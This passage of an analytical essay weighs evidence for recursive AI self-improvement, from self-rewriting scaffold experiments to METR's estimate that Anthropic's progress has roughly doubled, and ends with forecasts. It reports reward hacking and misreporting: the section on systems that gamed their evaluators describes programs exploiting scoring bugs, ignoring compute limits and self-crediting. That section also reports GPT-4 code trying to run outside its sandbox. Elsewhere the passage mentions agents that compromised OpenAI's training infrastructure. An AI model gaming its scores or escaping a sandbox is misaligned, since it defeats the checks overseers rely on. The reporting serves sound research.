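People who expect a closed loop to fall short disagree with different assumptions. Those who stress diminishing returns expect r to fall. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that more agents can do what good researchers do. That doubt and the concern about computing power for experiments both challenge the assumption that AI effort can replace human effort. Reed questions the measurements because he expects a system's scores on its own tests to rise much faster than its ability elsewhere. Ord describes an extreme case in which a model's METR time horizon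 becomes infinite because it never fails at the kinds of task in the test, though it could still be bad at learning new things.

AI companies could test some of these assumptions now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to find out how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for this.

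## Experiments with small self-improving systems

Researchers have been building small self-improving systems since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, a program proposes a change to its own code, and the change stays if the new version scores higher on a test. In most of the recent experiments, the code is a language model's scaffold (also called a harness), and the model's weights stay fixed.

According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history of self-improving AI, Lenat's EURISKO entered a 1981 national championship for Traveller TCS, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles and revised its strategy when it lost. It won the championship that year and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. The simulated battles gave it quick, clear feedback on its fleets, but it still ran out of ways to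 improve its own rules of thumb.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code, prompts the model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also code, the researchers could run it on itself. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle about finding a hidden rule from examples, some of which are wrong.

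With GPT-4, the average score started at 61% and rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and developing each further. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five new tasks, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

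With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by 3% or more. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Mistakes are especially harmful in a loop like this because a damaged improver makes all the later changes.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later changes can start from any archived version.

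Over 80 rounds, or about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agent gave itself more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two of the versions that led to the best agent scored worse than their predecessors, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full test it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Some loss is likely whenever researchers try many versions on a small test and pick the best, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. But much of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, and the one developed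 on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

In September 2026, the start-up Weco AI reported a similar experiment on an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of a second agent that trains models, designs algorithms and improves scaffolds. Every new version gets the same budget and is graded on data it never sees.

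AIDE² ran for eight days without human intervention and proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them beat the best version so far, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other runs produced only two and four improvements, respectively.

Seven successive improvements are less impressive than they sound, because luck alone would produce some. If the quality of each version were random, the tenth would have a one in ten chance of being the best so far, the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, and so on. Adding up these chances gives about four expected new records in 99 rewrites, most of them early, and only 1.3 from step 28 onwards. AIDE² had five from that point, at steps 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so its later rewrites probably built on the earlier ones.

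The gains also carried over to four other benchmarks, where the final agent always matched or beat the production agent. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the run. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four. The most useful changes seem to have been trying several strategies in parallel and shortening prompts, by a factor of up to 50 on some tests. Other changes did nothing, including a rule for avoiding lucky high scores that never affected which solution the agent chose.

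### Improving the code that trains models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms rather than its own scaffold. A language model changes a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best programs go into the next round. Schmid (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel (a small program that does one heavy calculation many times) used to train Gemini. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, add that AlphaEvolve improved circuits in production chips.

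These savings let Google train the next model more cheaply. But the kernel is only one part of training. If it took up 5% of the time, making it 23% faster would shorten the whole run by about 1%. To complete one cycle of self-improvement, that saving would have to lead to a better Gemini, and the better Gemini to better algorithms.

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simpler version called autoresearch. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that changes the program used to train a very small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error on test data has fallen. The agent ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 of the changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, making training about 12% faster, or an average of 0.6% per change. The improvements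 also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

Agents can make much bigger gains when the problem is newer. Anthropic had nine Claude-based agents study how a weak model can train a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and could try new methods.

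Both experiments are good examples of automated research, but neither used its results to improve the agents doing the research, so the agents were no better at research at the end than at the beginning. Karpathy's agent improved the training of a small model that could never have replaced it, and Anthropic's agents improved a training method without training themselves.

### Language models that train on their own outputs

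When a model trains on its own outputs, the gains go into its weights. In STaR, an early example from 2022, a model trains on the reasoning that led it to correct answers. If it gets every answer wrong, it has nothing to train on. STaR therefore gives the model the answers to problems it failed and has it work backwards to the reasoning.

A later method, SPIN, trains a model to tell human-written examples from the outputs of its own previous version. As the model gets better at imitating the examples, there is less difference to learn from. According to Huxiu, the human examples therefore limit how good the model can get. The gains should stall once the model's outputs match those examples, because the loop provides no information about what a better answer would look like.

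Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that succeed, doesn't have this limit, but it may only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether it also lets a model solve new ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the original models when they had one attempt at each problem. With many attempts, the advantage shrank, and sometimes the original model solved more of the problems at least once. Other researchers have found that training does widen the range of problems a model can solve, for example when it can use tools.

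This matters for a closed loop because the model learns in each round from its successes in the previous one. Suppose a model can solve 40 out of 100 problems given enough attempts. Training might raise its score on a single attempt from 15% to nearly 40%, which would look like rapid progress. But if it never solved any of the other 60, it would have no successes on them to learn from, and the gains would stop.

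### Systems that gamed their evaluators

Self-improving systems have often raised their scores without getting better. One of EURISKO's rules added its own name to the list of rules credited with a discovery, even when another rule had made it, and its usefulness rating rose almost to the maximum.

In the STOP experiments, some programs scored more than 1,000% accuracy on an early version of the puzzle because they returned their answers in an unexpected format and the scoring code miscounted the matches. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on computing, programs that ignored them performed better, so the improver selected those programs.

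In another experiment, the original code tested new programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do. GPT-4 tried to run code outside the sandbox in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Adding a warning not to turn off the sandbox made no significant difference. The models' comments typically gave efficiency as the reason for turning it off, and nothing in their plans suggested bad intent. But a self-improvement loop can still select such changes if they lead to higher scores.

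The evaluator can also change during training. In a method called Meta-Rewarding, a model judges its own answers and then judges its own judgements. Huxiu reports that the model drifted towards giving high scores.

AIDE² is an encouraging exception. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents wrote kernels that ran fast in an isolated test but didn't speed up real training by a similar amount. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although nothing in the run had rewarded the change. The production agent's rate was 39%, but there were only 38 cases, so the final agent did better in only about three of them. AIDE² also found and repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test failed. Hidden grading probably helped, since an agent gains little from exploiting a score that doesn't count.

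### Whether the improved system is a better improver

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at finding the next improvement. To test whether it has, researchers can give the original system and the improved system the same budget to improve a third agent. Suppose the original raises the agent's score by 10 points. If the improved system raises it by 12, it has become better at making improvements. If it also raises the score by 10, it hasn't, even if it is much better at other tasks.

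In the eight-day AIDE² run, Weco's production agent proposed all 99 rewrites and never changed, so none of the seven improvements helped to find the next one. The run therefore didn't test whether a system that improves itself gets better at finding further improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the best evidence of feedback so far. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making every change, while its descendants only took the tests. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The self-modifying version, in which improved agents made the changes, ended with higher scores on both benchmarks. The loop gain therefore seems to have been above zero, but it could have been well below 1, since even weak feedback would put the self-modifying version ahead.

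Rewriting a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this link may not exist in other fields. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, might be no better at editing its own code. The paper's agents, called hyperagents, can therefore also rewrite the part of the program that produces their successors. According to Schmid, some of the resulting changes, such as better ways of storing memories, helped in later runs and on different tasks. The agents had no control over the program that scored them.

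The most direct test is what Srikanth and colleagues call an "ignition test". They gave the self-improved agent from step 47 the production agent's job of proposing rewrites. Each agent did the job in three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs began by rewriting the same agent. The average final grade was 0.780 when the self-improved agent proposed the rewrites and 0.782 when the production agent did. Runs with the self-improved agent got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied too much and more runs would have been too expensive.

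The choice of comparison also makes the result hard to interpret. The production agent took two years of human work, so matching it is impressive for an agent only five successful automatic rewrites from a simple starting point. But the result doesn't show whether those rewrites made the agent better at making improvements. To find that out, the researchers would have had to give the original agent the same job.

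In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models edit the scaffolds of other agents on four kinds of task, in 180 runs, and scored the results on hidden questions. Claude Opus 5 was the best at improving the agents overall. The researchers also tested five successive releases each of Claude Opus and GPT, covering eight months, and found that newer releases were generally better at this.

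This is good evidence that more capable models are better at improving AI systems, which any self-sustaining loop requires. The loop also requires better scaffolds to lead to better models. That step was missing, because the companies had improved the newer models in the usual way, with people running the research.

Huxiu concluded in September 2026 that there was no adequate public evidence that improvements make later ones easier to find. That may be slightly too strong given the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run, but nobody has shown such an effect growing from one round to the next. Schmid would also require the system to raise the standard for judging its own work, without learning to cheat. This is reasonable because a system with a fixed test eventually reaches the maximum score.

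### What the starting scores would have predicted

Ordinary test scores would have predicted several of these results poorly. In the STOP experiments, GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% against 61%) because GPT-4 more often wrote complicated programs that ran out of time. But GPT-4's score then rose, while GPT-3.5's fell.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their original and final agents with different models. The SWE-bench scores were as follows:

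| Model | Original agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

The three models scored within four points of each other in the original scaffold and more than 26 points apart in the improved one, with their ranking reversed. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in the self-improvement run, so the table shows how well each model used a better scaffold, not how well it would have written one. Even so, tests in the original scaffold alone would have missed the larger difference between the models.

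Giving a model many attempts at each question can predict much more about how it will perform once improved. Kim and colleagues improved the scaffold of a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a set of 100 legal questions. Its average score on a single attempt rose by 25 points, 21 of them from questions it could already answer some of the time. Given 64 attempts at each question, it answered 53 correctly at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one. With the new scaffold, it beat a model six times its size by 16 points on a single attempt but was four points behind the larger model after 64.

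The exceptions occur when a new scaffold gives the model information it couldn't get before. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the model had to look up who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold kept searching for the original question and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new one searched for a name from its first results and answered correctly 122 times, which no number of attempts with the old scaffold would have predicted.

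The quality of the starting scaffold is a good guide to how much a loop will add. Ursekar and colleagues ran their experiment from three different starting points on two benchmarks. Their figures give these average scores:

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general questions) | Doesn't work | 0% | 31% |
| GAIA | OpenCode, a standard coding agent | 47.5% | 56% |
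| GAIA | Purpose-built research agent | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Doesn't work | 0% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench | Very simple agent | 24% | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38% | 39% |

The models added about 31 points to a scaffold that didn't work and about one point to the best ones. On both benchmarks, runs that began with nothing finished, on average, below OpenCode's starting level. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a simple starting agent, and AIDE² began with a pared-down one. The large gains of these two systems are therefore probably a poor guide to what the same loop would add to a company's best system.

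### From fixed weights to a new model

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts self-improving systems by what they can change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the model's architecture or the code. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can change all five, which it describes as theoretical. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only the code around a model.

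These experiments could understate what a system that trains its successor would achieve. A model with fixed weights keeps the same knowledge and judgement however good its scaffold becomes, so the loop may stop improving when the model runs out of ideas. A better successor might have new ideas, and it would also benefit from earlier work on the scaffold, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it scored 59.5% with an agent that an older model had written.

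Better models also help with different problems than better scaffolds do. On the hardest questions in one of Kim and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold found the answer at least once in 128 attempts 71% of the time. With improved scaffolds, the rate was between 71% and 73%, while switching to a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 78%. None of the 40 scaffolds from one run let the small model match the large one on these questions. If AI research depends on solving hard problems, experiments that change only the scaffold leave out an important source of progress.

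These experiments could also make self-improvement look much faster than it would be. AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days. If each had needed a three-month training run, testing them one after another would have taken almost 25 years. A company would test most ideas on small models first, as Karpathy did, and his improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers. But leading models are far larger than that, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

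A new model may also undo some of the earlier gains. On three of the four tasks in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, every improved scaffold lost part of its advantage when Ursekar and colleagues used it with a different model. A system that trained its successor might therefore have to redo part of the work of improving its scaffold in each generation.

Srikanth and colleagues warn that if a bad rewrite gets a high grade by chance, the loop will build on it from then on. Even with a small, cheap model inside the agent, they couldn't afford enough runs to rule out such errors. A company using full training runs would have far fewer results to go on, and it could lose months to each wrong choice.

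## Whether AI companies' own feedback loops already show in the data

In most experiments with small self-improving systems, the underlying model never changed. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and each new model helps build the next. If this help is already speeding up research, current trends include some of the feedback that a self-improving AI would depend on, and the size of the speedup is evidence of how strong a fuller loop would be.

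In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how they use AI in their own research. Most describe how much work AI does or how much more each researcher produces. These can increase a lot without the models improving any faster, because a company may still have to wait for chips, experiments or decisions.

### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to their quality.

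Claude has improved most at work with a clear goal. In a test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much faster real training would become.

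Anthropic has also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues cited this result as a sign that AI was becoming more useful in research. But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the copy of Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes the first result weaker evidence than it appears, because a model running its own research would have to do well in both situations.

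In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its own AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company based this figure on an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

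Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned it a level. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none was at level 5.

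One reason for caution is that Claude took part in the grading, and models tend to favour their own work. Another is that many tasks may have been just below the cut-off for level 4 in February. If so, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved them all to level 4 within a few months.

OpenAI's figures are similar. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the staff worked. But high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful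 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also reports that its agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. An AI system judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also thinks its overall progress will probably speed up less than its measures of agent use.

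### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct study of whether the models themselves are improving faster is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

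METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the same data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which models are best at and companies can most easily train for.

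The choice of models affects the result too. When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the unreleased models rule this out.

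METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is very unsure. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. If progress has doubled from one unit a year to two, 80% of the increase is 0.8 units, or 40% of all current progress. With the same 80%, AI's share of current progress would be 18% if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and 53% if it were three times as fast.

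Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted material. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal systems.

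Anthropic itself had reached a similar estimate. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a figure just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

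Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

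### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

A doubling may seem small when staff report that AI makes them many times faster, but one reason for the difference is that these reports are unreliable. Anthropic thought its staff's March estimate of a fourfold gain was somewhat too high. METR (2026) had written that the results of an earlier staff survey were of little use as evidence of overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it.

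Records of the code that people produce avoid some of these problems. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. One common assumption is that, all else equal, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power. With a power of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, and with a power of one half it raises output 2.8-fold. Kwa (2026) found a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone in every model he tried, but only if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

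But even if each researcher gets several times as much done, the models won't improve by the same factor. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to be to double overall progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the software uses that power. If each had been contributing one unit of progress a year, software would have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four without faster growth in computing power. If software had been contributing two units out of three, it would have to contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times as much as before.

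Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, tripling software progress requires nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times for software progress, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She then adds an allowance for the easy improvements that researchers have already used up at the faster pace.

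| What has to speed up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | 2 times |
| Software | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour, after several months of it | About 10 times |

Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelve times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but it isn't strong confirmation, because her estimate could be much higher or lower and self-reports often exaggerate. She also stresses that a tenfold gain would help more than having ten times as many people, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside, without having to manage or coordinate anyone.

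By the same calculation, if AI made researchers four times as productive, software progress would double. If software had been half of all progress, total progress would then be 1.5 times as fast. Predicting a self-improving AI's speed from staff productivity would therefore give far too high an estimate. Replacing the remaining people with AI would remove the limits on labour, but the AI would still have to train each new model and test each new idea.

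### Other causes of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in Anthropic's models, according to Lorica. Anthropic has been training them with more and more computing power, which could make them improve faster without any help from AI. Hiring is also an unlikely explanation. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its earlier rate, and steady growth would explain steady progress better than a doubling.

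The computing power that researchers use for experiments is harder to rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

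(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

AI would have to raise labour 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone. If computing power for experiments rose by the same factor as labour, a 2.5-fold increase in each would be enough. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters for predicting a closed loop, because a system limited to the chips it had would get only the gain from labour. In this example, a 2.5-fold increase in labour alone makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic regularly published how it divides its computing power, as it has proposed, outsiders could estimate how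 much of the acceleration came from labour and how much from computing power.

OpenAI's data have the same problem. Experiments per researcher and the use of coding agents both reached record highs in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

New training methods are the most serious alternative explanation for faster AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup.

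After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speedup was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once. If reasoning explains OpenAI's speedup, it could also explain Anthropic's, and Anthropic would just have adopted the method on a large scale later. This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers, since the earlier trend would already include OpenAI's faster pace.

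METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed at first, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast. In support, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more research labour, which hiring alone wouldn't provide. This is reasonable in theory, but nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's progress after 2024 as roughly steady at its new rate. A new training method can apparently keep progress faster for a year or more, with little help from agents at the beginning. The public scores therefore can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, and METR's evidence against it may be in the parts Anthropic redacted.

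### A single step or a rising pace

These explanations lead to very different predictions. METR's central estimate is that in the year after October 2025, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. If a new training method raised the pace once and the pace then stayed constant, the second year will bring another 1.9 years' worth of progress.

Now suppose instead that the pace was still normal in October 2025, and that each gain in capability has raised it since:

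dy/dt = 1 + ay

For y to reach 1.9 after one year, a has to be about 1.17. By the end of that year, progress is 3.2 times as fast as it used to be, and the second year brings 6.1 years' worth of progress at the old rate. This is an extreme case, because the equation assumes that feedback causes all of the acceleration and leaves out diminishing returns. But it has the same first-year average as the single step and predicts more than three times as much progress in the second year.

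In principle, the shape of the curve within the first year would show which is closer to the truth. But Anthropic builds only a limited number of models in a year. Estimates of even the average rate range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and it is harder still to tell whether the rate was rising. Another year of data would help much more than a better analysis of the first year's data.

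Cotra expects the acceleration to compound by default and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

The pace also depends on what companies decide. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models took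 up about 85% of the freed capacity. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would not have predicted such a pause, and its effects may be hard to distinguish from diminishing returns afterwards.

These figures also don't mean that Claude is a working seed AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported in June that Anthropic thought AI might be close to designing its own successors, but Anthropic also wrote that this had not happened yet. People still chose the problems and decided which results to trust, and a seed AI would have to make those choices itself.

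Anthropic answers that progress may not need much of this judgement, because big new ideas, such as the transformer, come years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at such work, so even if it never learned to choose research directions well, each person could direct far more research than before. This supports the idea of a strong but partial loop that still includes people. But if directing the research took up 5% of the original work and people did it no faster, the whole process could never go more than 20 times faster, however good Claude became at the rest.

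### What researchers expect

Forecasts made before METR's assessment now look too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In the August 2025 forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% or less. METR's result doesn't settle whether that will happen, because it covers one company over one year and uses a benchmark index. But a doubling within about a year is much of the way to a tripling, and METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's acceleration was already close to threefold.

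Several people have since changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is coming very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His new forecast fits his older view that AI would take over research gradually and that people would see the acceleration as it happened. Patel, who has stressed how much data current models need, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

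OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Such dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. But if it follows an S-curve, in which the ratio of Claude-led work to other work keeps growing at the same percentage rate, the share will pass 90% by February 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the curve implies. This may be too optimistic if, as OpenAI expects, the hardest tasks to automate become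 the main bottlenecks.
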